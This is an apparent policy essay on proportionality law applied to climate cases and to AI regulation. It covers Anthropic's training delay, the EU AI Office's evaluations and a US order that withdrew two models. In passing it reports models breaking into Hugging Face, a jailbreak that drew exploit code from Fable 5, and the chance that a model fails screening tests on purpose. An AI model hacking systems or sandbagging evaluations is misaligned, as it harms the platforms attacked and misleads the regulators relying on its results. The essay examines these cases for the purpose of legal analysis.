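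In December 2019, the Dutch Supreme Court rejected the argument that a state's small share of emissions, or other states' inaction, excuses it from acting. It upheld an order to cut emissions by at least 25%, relying on the rights to life and to private and family life in the European Convention on Human Rights. The court held that each country must do its part, because if one state could use this excuse, every state could, and nobody would be accountable. It also said that "no reduction is negligible", because the world can emit only a limited amount of carbon dioxide before warming passes a given level, and every tonne avoided leaves more of that amount.

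The European Court of Human Rights took the same position in *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland*, a case brought by a Swiss association of older women, who are especially vulnerable to heatwaves. Switzerland produces about 0.1% of the world's emissions, but in April 2024 the Grand Chamber held that a state's duty depends on its own capabilities and not on what other states do. It was enough that reasonable measures could have had a "real prospect" of changing the outcome or reducing the harm, without proof that the harm would have been avoided "but for" Switzerland's failings. Switzerland lost largely because it had not set a limit on its total future emissions. The court gave states little discretion over whether to aim for adequate cuts, but wide discretion over how to achieve them.

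### Why Shell did better

The environmental group Milieudefensie tried to apply the reasoning of *Urgenda* to a company. In May 2021 the District Court of The Hague ordered Shell to cut its net emissions by 45% from their 2019 level by 2030, including the emissions of customers who burn its fuel. Shell had argued that competitors would take its place, but the judges considered this uncertain.

The Hague Court of Appeal overturned the order against Shell in November 2024. It agreed that Shell has a duty to limit its emissions, and based that duty partly on human rights, so it did not accept that rivals' behaviour frees a company from responsibility. The judges saw no need for an order covering emissions from Shell's own operations, because Shell had promised to halve them by 2030 from their 2016 level and had already cut them by 31%.

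Most of the dispute concerned customers' emissions. The appeal judges found no scientific agreement on the percentage that an individual oil and gas company should cut. A customer who replaces coal with Shell's gas, for example, may lower the world's emissions while raising Shell's. They also thought the order would not work, because Shell resells a lot of fuel that other companies produce and could comply by reselling less. Other traders would take over the sales, and customers would burn the same fuel.

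The judges treated production differently, writing that investments in new oil and gas fields might conflict with Shell's duty, but Milieudefensie had not asked for an order about production. In February 2025 the group appealed to the Dutch Supreme Court, which reviews questions of law and does not rehear the facts. In May 2025 the group announced a second case over Shell's new fields, in which Shell could not simply answer that another trader would sell the same barrels.

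The courts treated states and Shell differently for several reasons. Governments had signed climate treaties, and there was wide agreement that developed countries should cut emissions by 25% to 40% by 2020, so the Dutch judges could measure the state against a standard. They had no such figure for Shell. A government can also regulate everyone who burns fuel on its territory, while Shell could give up a sale without any customer burning less. Finally, the Netherlands used the argument about others to deny that it had to do more, while Shell used it successfully only to show that one particular order would be useless.

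### From oil to AI models

A frontier developer is more like Shell than the Netherlands. It is a private company, no treaty assigns it a share of the effort, and a court would struggle to set a limit on a model's size or speed. Under the Hague court's reasoning, a developer would still have a duty of care, and could cite what its rivals would do only to show that a particular restriction would achieve nothing.

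The strength of the argument that others would do it anyway depends largely on what the company does. If a cloud company stops reselling access to another developer's model, its customers can get the same model from another reseller, just as Shell's customers can get the same petrol elsewhere. Training a new model is closer to opening a new oil field, because the company adds something that did not exist. A rival may train an equivalent, but that takes time, and nobody has the capability until then.

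AI models also differ from oil in ways that help both sides of the argument. Petrol does the same harm whoever sells it, but a careful developer's model may be much safer than a careless one's. A developer can therefore argue that its replacement would make matters worse, whereas Shell could argue this only where coal would replace its fuel. But every company that holds a dangerous model gives thieves another target, so having fewer such companies would reduce the risk even if one remained.

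The Dutch Supreme Court's physical reason applies less well to AI. Because carbon dioxide accumulates, a small country's cut has a small but certain effect. But the first badly guarded release of a model that can hack may do most of the damage, and a later company's restraint may then achieve very little. The court's other reason, that nobody is accountable if everyone can point to someone else, applies to five AI companies at least as well as to nearly 200 states.

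Amodei partly accepts this responsibility. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. He does not make this depend on what rivals do, although the argument from rivals assumes they would continue. The promise makes sense only if a company is responsible for what it builds even when others would build it too.

### A delay of six weeks, or of two to three days

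On 30 November 2026, in his second essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment (how reliably it behaves as its developers intend) and to protect its weights from theft. No incident had prompted the delay. In the passage that StanislavKrym reproduces, Amodei called the delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

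The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used its model of AI progress to estimate that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the group thinks this figure is slightly too low (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). The main assumption is that Anthropic's other research continues. Its staff can still run experiments, find better training methods and improve existing models, so they can start pretraining in January with better methods than they had in November.

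Lifland expects more from another of Amodei's proposals, a waiting period of 60 to 90 days during which a company may not use a much stronger new model to develop the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, made similar estimates using the group's latest model.

| Measure | Assumptions | Estimated delay |
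|---|---|---|
| Pretraining six weeks later | Other research continues | Dangerous capabilities: 2–3 days (Lifland) |
| 14-day wait | Applies throughout the period of rapid progress | Full automation of AI research: about 2 weeks; of nearly all office work: about 4 weeks (Lifland). Superintelligence: 37 days (Gould and Bostock) |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement (Lifland) | Full automation of AI research: about 2 months; of nearly all office work: 3.5–5 months (Lifland). Superintelligence: 126 days for a 60-day wait (Gould and Bostock) |

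A wait can delay later milestones by more than its own length, because each new model arrives late and so starts speeding up work on its successor later. Gould and Bostock explain that the effect is limited because researchers keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly weaker. All these numbers come from the same family of models, so their agreement is weak evidence. Lifland describes his figures for the 60- to 90-day wait as medians of wide distributions. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) compares the 14-day offer to a driver lost in fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 km/h to 85.

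The two-to-three-day estimate is a poor measure of what Anthropic said it was trying to achieve. If its engineers use the six weeks to make the weights much harder to steal, the delay will have been worthwhile even if dangerous capabilities arrive no later than they otherwise would have. Outsiders can judge that only if the company reports what it improved. Another commenter under StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic might be using the time and computing power to refine newly trained models, as it would have done anyway.

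If a six-week delay barely affects when a company reaches its next milestones, it also barely affects the company's position relative to its rivals, which weakens the claim that careful developers can't delay without falling behind. OpenAI also paused some internal work in August on its Astra model, which appeared able to find and exploit unknown software flaws on its own, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI pauses AI model work amid cyber concerns* (2026) reported. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* describes the stronger monitoring and security that the company introduced. OpenAI has since released Astra and remains one of the leading developers. These two short pauses show that a leading company need not work at full speed all the time, though they don't prove that a long pause would be harmless.

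### How coordination changes the comparator

When a company claims that it has to keep pace, it compares going ahead with stopping alone. Stopping alone gains at most the time it takes the next company to reach the same point. If others stop too, the limit is the time it takes the first developer outside the agreement to get there. Amodei's figures give a rough idea of the difference.

| Who holds back | Who might get there first instead | Time gained, at most |
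|---|---|---|
| The leading American company | Another American company | A few months |
| All American companies | A Chinese company | About 6 to 12 months |
| American and Chinese companies | Someone outside the agreement, or a participant who cheats | As long as the agreement holds |

These gaps would shrink if the followers kept working while the leaders waited, and grow if the followers depended on copying the leaders. Either way, they are a problem for Amodei, who wrote in September that an extra year or two before critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. By his own figures, American companies could seldom gain that much time without China's cooperation. The third step of his September plan was cooperation with authoritarian governments, but Lifland notes that there is little about it in the second essay.

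Lifland and his colleagues think many years are necessary, and would pause AI research as soon as possible while negotiating an international agreement. If China refused, they would resume as slowly as they could without losing to it. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small, while Lifland does not believe anyone is a year or two away from knowing how to control superintelligent AI. They therefore disagree largely about how hard the safety problem is. A plan that gains six months fails the suitability step if the problem would take ten years to solve, while a ten-year pause is more than the aim requires if one year would be enough.

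Whether coordination is possible is partly a factual question, and developers have begun to propose ways to do it. *Coordinated pausing*, an early proposal by Alaga and Schuett, suggested that a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities should pause, notify the others, and have them pause related work too. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, now suggests that developers agree on limits they would not cross until they can understand and monitor AI better. He would base these limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) consider this useful but inferior to other methods, because companies could manipulate the measure. Pachocki concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and doesn't capture progress made after pretraining.

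Amodei warns that some useful kinds of coordination between companies are legally difficult and need government support. Competition law, which stops rivals from agreeing to limit what they make, is an obvious obstacle. An international agreement would also need inspections, which could expose company secrets, and it would deprive people of some benefits while it lasted. A developer may reasonably call coordination difficult for these reasons, but "infeasible" is a stronger claim, and the leaders of these companies influence how feasible it is. The United States and China have already set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, according to Amodei, and the White House has backed independent evaluators inside AI companies. A developer that publicly supports joint limits, and accepts them when offered, has a much stronger case that it cannot slow down alone than one that lobbies against them.

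### The suit to halt frontier development

On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. They rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and quote warnings from the companies' leaders that AI could threaten humanity (Claims Journal, *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*, 2026).

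Suing five developers together removes much of the argument that rivals would carry on anyway. OpenAI can't tell the judge that Anthropic would continue, because the same order would stop both. The companies can still point to China and to American developers outside the case. On Amodei's figures, an order that held back all the leading American developers might gain 6 to 12 months before a Chinese company caught up. Even a few months would satisfy the Strasbourg court's "real prospect" standard if people used them to reduce the danger, but that standard applies to states under a European treaty, not to companies in California.

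One of the tests California courts have used to decide what is unfair to consumers weighs the harm of a practice against its usefulness. This resembles a balancing test more than a necessity test, so the companies may not have to show that nothing milder would work. The plaintiffs carry the burden of proof, and a private plaintiff under this law must also have lost money or property, which is difficult to show when the main harm has not yet happened. The executives' warnings are good evidence that the companies know of the risk, but they do not establish that a halt would reduce it, and Milieudefensie lost its order against Shell partly on that kind of question. It would help the plaintiffs to have evidence of how far behind the other developers are and what safety researchers could finish before they caught up.

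## When the test protects developers from regulators

Courts developed the proportionality test to restrain public authorities, so a developer can also use it to challenge a safety rule. The developer is then the one claiming a right, and a regulator that wants to test, delay or withdraw a model has to explain why a milder measure would not be enough. In another case, the same company may have to prove necessity itself.

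### The limit in EU law

Under Article 5(4) of the Treaty on European Union, EU action "shall not exceed what is necessary to achieve the objectives of the Treaties". This requirement binds lawmakers and the Commission even where no right is at stake. Article 16 of the Charter of Fundamental Rights also protects the freedom to conduct a business. A rule that keeps a company from releasing a model limits that freedom, so it has to meet the conditions in Article 52(1) of the Charter.

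The test protects companies less than it protected phone customers in *Digital Rights Ireland*. In *Sky Österreich* (2013), the CJEU held that authorities may limit business freedom in a broad range of ways in the public interest. When EU lawmakers make complex economic or technical choices, the court usually asks only whether a measure is manifestly inappropriate. A developer would therefore be unlikely to overturn the AI Act's duty to test models for severe risks. It would have a better chance of overturning a specific demand, such as an order to hand over a model's weights.

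Such a challenge succeeded in a 1991 case that Mougan and colleagues cite. The Commission had refused to exempt a Munich university's Japanese electron microscope from import duty, saying that a European company made an equivalent one. The court accepted that the Commission needs discretion in technical matters, but struck down the decision because the Commission had consulted experts without the right knowledge, had not let the university state its case, and had given inadequate reasons.

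### The code of practice and its enforcement

The AI Act puts extra duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. It presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how developers can meet their duties on transparency, copyright, and safety and security.

Signing the code is voluntary, and a developer may comply with the Act in another way. That makes the Act's rules easier to defend at the necessity step, because a company that knows a cheaper way to reach the same level of safety can use it. Meta refused to sign, complaining that the code went far beyond the Act. xAI signed only the safety chapter.

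The drafters had already reduced some demands on companies. Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris (2025), in *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional*, criticized a draft that required companies to assess only four risks: weapons of mass destruction, hacking, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Assessing risks to privacy and other fundamental rights had become optional. At a workshop on the draft, a participant defended lighter requirements by saying that Europe should not miss out on AI. The participant was making a balancing argument, weighing rights against innovation without identifying a less burdensome assessment that would find the same problems. The final code kept the four risks and also requires signatories to look for others, including risks to fundamental rights.

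Since 2 August 2026 the Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the rules. It can evaluate models, restrict their sale and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

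On 24 August the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information, with additional questions for those whose models pose systemic risks. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office now expects companies to have their documentation ready and to have signed the code or found another way to comply.

The AI Act itself requires the office to try a milder measure first when checking whether a company complies. The office may evaluate the model only if the information it has requested is insufficient. It can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks. Some politicians want it to act sooner. In July OpenAI confirmed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to the Chinese business outlet Yicai (2026), Brando Benifei, who had helped steer the AI Act through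 the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post.

### How much testing is too much

Mougan and colleagues, several of whom work at the AI Office, try to turn the proportionality test into a method for choosing evaluations. On their reading, an evaluation is suitable if it provides a minimum amount of information about the risk. It has to resemble real conditions, detect differences between models, measure abilities relevant to that risk, and meet scientific standards. It is necessary if no less burdensome evaluation is at least as informative. It is balanced if the burden does not clearly outweigh the information.

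The burden of an evaluation includes the cost of developing and running it and any intrusion on the business, such as interrupting a service or requiring access to sensitive parts of a model. Regulators should weigh this burden against the company's size and consider how much of it the company caused itself. For example, a developer that announces a launch for Friday has little ground to object that a two-week test would delay it.

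The article compares three ways of testing whether a model could help someone find and exploit unknown flaws in open-source software.

| Evaluation | How it works | Burden |
|---|---|---|
| HonestCyberEval | Shows the model the code that contains an artificial flaw | Low |
| BountyBench | Sets a wider range of tasks under conditions closer to experts' work | Higher; needs several connected systems |
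| CyberGym | Uses many more flaws, which makes the results more reliable | Apparently the highest |

All three can be necessary, because each offers a level of information that the others can't provide for less money. The article gives no costs, so the figures here are invented. Suppose a regulator scores information from 0 to 100 and requires at least 25. Test A costs €20,000 and scores 30, test B costs €100,000 and scores 60, and test C costs €400,000 and scores 80. All three pass. A fourth test that costs €150,000 and scores 55 is unnecessary, because B provides more information for less money.

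The necessity step therefore does little to protect the developer. It rules out wasteful tests, but the regulator can still choose the €400,000 test, and the developer must then argue at the balancing step that 20 more points are not worth €300,000. The "equally effective" reading favours whoever wants the more intrusive measure, as it did with the changing-room camera. A developer challenging a test would do better with Maduro's "adequate" reading, though it would want the "equally effective" reading when defending its own use of personal data.

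Mougan and colleagues suggest starting with the cheap test and moving to harder ones if the result is worrying or unclear. If a model can't exploit a flaw it has been shown, it probably can't find and exploit one on its own. At the invented costs, giving 20 models test A and five of them test C would cost €2.4 million, while giving all 20 test C would cost €8 million. The code of practice has a similar rule. But the saving goes mainly to developers of weaker models, because a frontier model will usually succeed at the screening test and need the harder ones too. The method also assumes that a model that fails the screening test was really trying to succeed.

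Even a demanding test can stop being informative. Mythos Preview scored only slightly higher than Opus 4.8 on CyberGym, although it was much better at writing working exploits. A regulator that relied on CyberGym alone would have missed most of that difference. An evaluation that no longer separates dangerous models from safer ones fails the suitability step, so proportionality can require a harder test as well as a less burdensome one.

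### The American order to withdraw two models

In June 2026 the US government took a much more intrusive measure and explained it far less. On 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off access to the models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

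The government published neither the order nor its reasons. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described a letter that cited national security without giving details, and verbal evidence of a narrow "jailbreak" (a way around the model's safeguards). Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later traced the concern to Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic found that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tried could write the same exploit code.

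Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the likely legal basis. The Act lets the Commerce Department privately send a company a letter saying it needs a licence for activities that may involve developing weapons of mass destruction. Officials often use these letters to stop chip sales to particular customers, but had never issued one this broad. Anthropic complied and negotiated. It would have had few ways to challenge the order in court, because Congress exempted most decisions under the Act from ordinary administrative review.

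A court applying the full proportionality test would have accepted national security as an aim but asked for a more precise one, such as keeping foreign attackers from using Fable 5 to find software flaws. If Anthropic's tests were right, the order was barely suitable for that aim, because attackers could get the same help from a Chinese model. The government could have answered that the technique might also work for more dangerous requests, since Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model. That worry was reasonable on the first day, and government testers could have checked it. But it doesn't explain the withdrawal of Mythos 5, which approved partners were already using without the hacking filters.

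At the necessity step, the government would have had to explain why it rejected several milder measures.

| Milder measure | What the government would have had to show |
|---|---|
| Suspend Fable 5 only | Mythos 5's approved partners were themselves a danger |
| Pass more coding requests to Opus 4.8 | The technique would also defeat broader filters |
| Set a deadline for a repair | Serious misuse was likely before the deadline |
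| Bar particular countries or customers | Attackers would easily get around a narrower ban |
| Limit Mythos 5 to selected US organisations | These organisations could not safely use it on 12 June |

The government accepted the last of these after two weeks. On 26 June it cleared Mythos 5 for "certain trusted partners", with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick citing "significant progress", Fortune (2026) reported. It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. The filter did not exist on 12 June, so it can't prove that the original order was unnecessary. But the approved partners had been using Mythos 5 since its release.

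*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Lutnick's letter attached conditions. Anthropic agreed to detect and fix security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on procedures for future models, and the department kept the power to reimpose the controls. The government could have sought these promises before ordering a shutdown. It might reply that Anthropic made them because of the shutdown, but Anthropic had already let officials test the safeguards before release.

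The government would also have had to explain why it singled out Anthropic. The British Treasury lost *Bank Mellat* largely because it gave no such explanation. At the balancing step, Anthropic would have pointed to the hundreds of millions of people who lost access to Fable 5. It argued that withdrawing every model with a narrow jailbreak would stop new releases across the industry, because nobody can yet make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks.

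### "Least restrictive means" in American courts

American judges have their own necessity test, called strict scrutiny, for laws that regulate speech because of its content. The government must show that the law serves a compelling interest by the least restrictive means, and few laws survive. In August 2025 a federal judge applied this test in *Kohls v Bonta* to a California law against election deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, audio or video. He accepted that protecting elections was a compelling interest but struck the law down because California could have used less restrictive means.

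Advertising and other commercial speech get less protection. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, explain that courts may uphold a limit if it directly advances a substantial interest and is no more extensive than necessary. Courts are more lenient still when a law only makes a company disclose uncontroversial facts. Which standard applies is at issue in xAI's challenge to a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law but applied the substantial-interest test, and warned that xAI might still win. xAI appealed, and CAIDP, in *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, expected a ruling later in the year.

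Sokhansanj and Arnold think a law is safer from legal challenge if it requires facts, such as where training data came from, than if it requires judgements. An appeals court blocked a California law on children's online safety because it made companies give opinions about risk. Laws that require developers to publish risk assessments could face the same problem, because an assessment of dangers and alternatives consists largely of judgements. Outsiders need these published assessments to test a developer's claim of necessity.

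Companies have also begun to argue that models are speech. In April 2026 xAI challenged Colorado's AI law, arguing that developing a model is an "expressive act", according to JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill*. If courts agree, many safety rules could face strict scrutiny. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* argues in response that a chatbot's output is often not a message from any person, since everyone at the company might disagree with it. This argument is persuasive for a rule about hacking abilities, but less so for one that dictates how a model should discuss race.

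### Arbitrary control, or a burden on caution?

The June order is the best recent argument for reviewing safety measures strictly. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the resulting system "arbitrary, post-hoc" and raised the suspicion that the administration was punishing a company it had fought over military uses of AI. Nobody has proved that motive, but such a motive would be harder to hide if the government had to give reasons and compare alternatives. Anthropic itself wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law.

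Secrecy has continued since then, and an outsider can't argue that a rule goes too far without knowing what it requires. The administration reportedly finalised a framework for frontier models in early August without publishing it, according to Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. In October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) said it was still unclear which models the framework covered.

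Those who want more precaution worry that the test will mostly help developers. A regulator may have to prove that a milder measure would fail, while the developer holds the model and the test results and employs most of the experts. If the danger has not yet caused any harm, the regulator also has no past cases to cite. A lawsuit over one rule can also weaken others. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports fears that a win for xAI would undermine AI transparency laws generally.

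Courts can address much of this concern by requiring less justification for less intrusive measures. A request for test results places little burden on a frontier developer and gives the regulator the evidence it needs for any later decision. An order to withdraw a model affects every user, so it needs stronger reasons. EU law roughly follows this pattern. American law can do nearly the reverse, because courts may apply strict scrutiny to a duty to publish a risk assessment but hardly review an export-control order that shuts down a model.

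Emergencies remain difficult because a government that waits for full evidence may act too late. A law could let officials suspend a model immediately on limited evidence, with the order lapsing unless they gave a court written reasons within a week. Under that rule, the Commerce Department would have had until 19 June to explain why approved partners could not keep using Mythos 5.

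## Weighing rare catastrophes against ordinary benefits

A court reviewing an emergency order against an AI model would eventually have to weigh the danger against the order's drawbacks. This is difficult when the danger is an event that would kill a great many people but will probably never happen, and the drawbacks are ordinary, such as slower programming or a delayed cure. Judges developed the balancing step mostly in cases where the harm had already happened or was certain to follow, so it isn't obvious how they should count a small chance of a very large harm.

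### Alexy's weight formula

The best-known account of balancing comes from the German legal philosopher Robert Alexy (2003), in *On Balancing and Subsumption*. His basic rule is that the more a measure damages one right or principle, the more important it must be to satisfy the other. He expresses this as a formula for what he calls the "concrete weight" of a right, *Q* for short:

*Q* = (*I*₁ × *W*₁ × *R*₁) ÷ (*I*₂ × *W*₂ × *R*₂)

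| Term | Meaning | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| *I*₁ | How badly the measure interferes with the right | Light 1, moderate 2, serious 4 |
| *I*₂ | How badly the competing aim would suffer without the measure | Light 1, moderate 2, serious 4 |
| *W*₁, *W*₂ | How important the right and the aim are in general, apart from this case | The same three steps; equal values cancel out |
| *R*₁, *R*₂ | How reliable the factual assumptions on each side are | Reliable 1, plausible 1/2, not evidently false 1/4 |

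If *Q* is above 1, the right prevails and the measure is disproportionate. If it is below 1, the measure stands. If it is exactly 1, the two sides have equal weight and the legislature may choose.

Alexy illustrates the formula with the case of *Titanic*, a satirical magazine that a court had ordered to pay 12,000 marks to a paraplegic reserve officer. The magazine had called him a "born Murderer" in a series of jokes about people's surnames at birth, and later a "cripple". The Federal Constitutional Court considered the damages a serious interference with free expression. It thought the "born Murderer" joke had harmed the officer moderately at most, so *Q* was 4 ÷ 2 = 2, and the court overturned the damages for it. It considered "cripple" a serious humiliation, so *Q* was 4 ÷ 4 = 1, and it upheld those damages.

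The reliability terms matter when the facts are in doubt. When the same court upheld Germany's ban on cannabis, it found the legislature's belief that public health required a criminal ban merely plausible. That halves the weight of public health from 4 to 2. Alexy infers that the judges can't have thought the ban a serious interference with liberty, because a serious interference would have made *Q* equal to 4 ÷ 2 = 2, and the ban would have failed.

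German judges don't assign these numbers themselves. *Alexy and the German Model of Proportionality* argues that Alexy's theory only partly describes the Federal Constitutional Court's practice, and fits least well when the court strikes down a law.

### One in ten and one in ten million

Suppose a regulator wants to delay an AI model for six months, which would cost €1 billion. Without the delay, there is some chance that attackers will use the model to kill a million people. The delay would eliminate that chance. A judge rates the interference with the developer's business as moderate (2) and the harm from an attack as serious (4). To keep the arithmetic simple, she gives the two principles equal general importance, although Alexy would rank life above most freedoms.

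| Chance of the attack | Evidence for that figure | *Q* | Expected deaths | Cost per expected death avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | Reliable | 2 ÷ 4 = 1/2 | 100,000 | €10,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | Reliable | 2 ÷ 4 = 1/2 | 0.1 | €10 billion |
| 1 in 10 | Not evidently false | 2 ÷ (4 × 1/4) = 2 | 100,000 | €10,000 |

The first two risks get the same score, although one is a million times as likely as the other, because *R* measures how well the evidence supports a claim, and a risk of 1 in 10 million can be very well supported. The result in the third row is worse, because the delay fails even though it would save a million times as many lives on average as the delay in the second row, which passes.

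The judge could avoid the first problem by rating a tiny chance of a massacre as a light harm. *Q* would then be 2 ÷ 1 = 2 and the delay would fail, which is the sensible result. The formula allows this, but three steps can't represent a millionfold difference. Alexy also offers a nine-step scale from 1 to 256, which is still far too narrow. Both scales also have a ceiling, so an attack that kills a million people may score no higher than one that kills a thousand.

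Poor evidence raises a different problem. Suppose half the experts put the chance of an attack at 1 in 10 and half at 1 in 1,000, and the judge has no reason to prefer either group. The average is about 1 in 20, or 50,000 expected deaths. On Alexy's scale, the experts' disagreement counts only against the regulator. Experts nearly always disagree about a catastrophe without precedent, so this gives a large advantage to whoever wants to go ahead.

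Expected deaths are an unsafe substitute because anyone can make up a probability. If the imagined harm is human extinction, even a one-in-a-million chance comes to about 8,000 expected deaths, so a party with no evidence could win by naming a large enough disaster. The reliability term guards against this. A judge could get the same protection by first asking whether the evidence supports any range of probabilities, and then using that range without discounting the harm again.

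Alexy would probably accept much of this. He writes that legal scales have to be crude, and that the numbers only illustrate judgements that lawyers must defend with arguments. This is a reasonable answer for insults and health warnings, where people can distinguish only about three steps, but it is less satisfactory for risks, since engineers and insurers routinely distinguish 1 in 10 from 1 in 10 million.

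### The formula applied to the EU's AI Act

The AI Act sorts most AI systems by use into four risk categories: unacceptable (banned), high, limited and minimal. Novelli, Casolari and colleagues (2024), in *AI Risk Assessment*, would sort them by realistic scenarios instead. They first estimate how likely and how severe the harm is, using a method from climate research that considers the hazard, who is exposed, how vulnerable they are, and what safeguards exist. They then use Alexy's formula to check whether the rules for a system's category restrict useful AI too much.

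Their example is software that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. They score the restriction's interference with public safety at 16, on a scale they have extended beyond Alexy's, and the general importance of safety at 4. They score both terms at 4 for the competing principle that people should answer only for their own guilt. Dividing the products gives 64 ÷ 16 = 4.

For Alexy, a score of 4 would clearly show that the restriction was unjustified. Novelli and colleagues accept anything from 1 to 4, because they are testing whether a safeguard's burden is grossly disproportionate to its benefit, not merely larger. They would change the category if the score rose above 4 or fell below 1, which would suggest that the rules were too soft.

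They leave out the reliability terms for simplicity and put likelihood into a separate grid, whose lowest band runs from 0 to 20%. A catastrophe with a 1 in 10 chance therefore again falls in the same band as one with a 1 in 10 million chance. Both are rated "limited risk" even when the harm is of the most severe kind, and for that category the Act mainly requires companies to tell people that they are dealing with AI.

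The authors concede that others might fill in the boxes differently. Probability bands of 20 percentage points are adequate for software that often makes mistakes about defendants, but the authors also recommend the method for general-purpose AI, where the worst harms are rare. Bands that shrink tenfold at each step, from 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 and so on, would work better there.

### Half a million faces

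Catastrophic risk also raises the question of how to count people who each bear only a little of the harm. The Court of Appeal of England and Wales considered this in a facial recognition case, *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020).

South Wales Police mounted cameras on vans and poles in busy places, measured the face of everyone who passed, and compared the measurements with a watchlist of usually 400 to 800 people. The system may have scanned 500,000 faces in about 50 deployments. It immediately deleted the data of anyone who did not match. Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, said it had captured his face twice in Cardiff, near a shopping street in December 2017 and at a defence exhibition the following March. The police made two arrests during the first deployment. During the second, they identified one person on the watchlist but arrested nobody.

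Bridges won his appeal in August 2020, mainly because the rules gave individual officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to place the cameras. The court did not then need to consider proportionality, but it did so because both sides had argued it. Nobody disputed the necessity step, so the only question was balancing. Bridges's lawyer said the lower court should have counted the effect on everyone the cameras had scanned, not just on his client.

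The judges disagreed. Bridges had complained about what the police did to him on two particular days, and the effect on him was negligible. The effect on each of the others was equally negligible, and so slight a harm did not gain weight because more people suffered it. "It is not a question of simple multiplication", they wrote, because balancing calls for judgement, not mathematics.

This reasoning is a weak defence of a model that adds only slightly to each person's risk of death, though a developer might cite it. However many faces the police scan, nobody in the crowd suffers anything worse than a scan. But if each of eight billion people faces a separate 1-in-10-million chance of dying, about 800 of them will die. If there is instead a single 1-in-10-million chance that everyone dies together, the average is still 800 deaths, although the most likely number is zero. Each person's risk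 is the same in both cases, so a judge who looks only at that risk can't tell them apart.

The Court of Appeal also limited its ruling, accepting that a court may have to count everyone affected when someone challenges a general measure, such as a policy or a law. In the data retention cases, the CJEU condemned laws partly because they covered practically the whole population. Releasing a model worldwide is much more like a general measure than like two days of filming in Cardiff.

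If small harms to different people can't be added together, small benefits shouldn't be either. A developer that relied on *Bridges* to dismiss a slight risk to everyone could hardly then claim that saving a billion users ten minutes a week outweighs a serious harm to a few.

### The hijacked aircraft

Some harms may be impossible to justify by any benefit. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Germany passed a law that let the defence minister order the air force to shoot down a passenger plane if hijackers were going to use it as a weapon and nothing else would stop them. Suppose a hijacked plane with 100 passengers is heading for a stadium with 50,000 people inside. The passengers will almost certainly die whatever the minister does. If only expected deaths matter, he should give the order.

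The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 15 February 2006* (2006) struck the provision down. The court held that shooting down the plane would violate the right to life together with the guarantee of human dignity if innocent people were on board. A state that kills passengers to save others treats those passengers as objects in its rescue operation. DW's *Court Scraps Law on Shooting Down Hijacked Planes* reported that the court's president, Hans-Jürgen Papier, called the protection of dignity "strict". The court also held, on grounds unrelated to dignity, that the federal legislature had no power to pass such a rule, according to its press release, *Authorisation to shoot down aircraft in the Aviation Security Act void* (2006).

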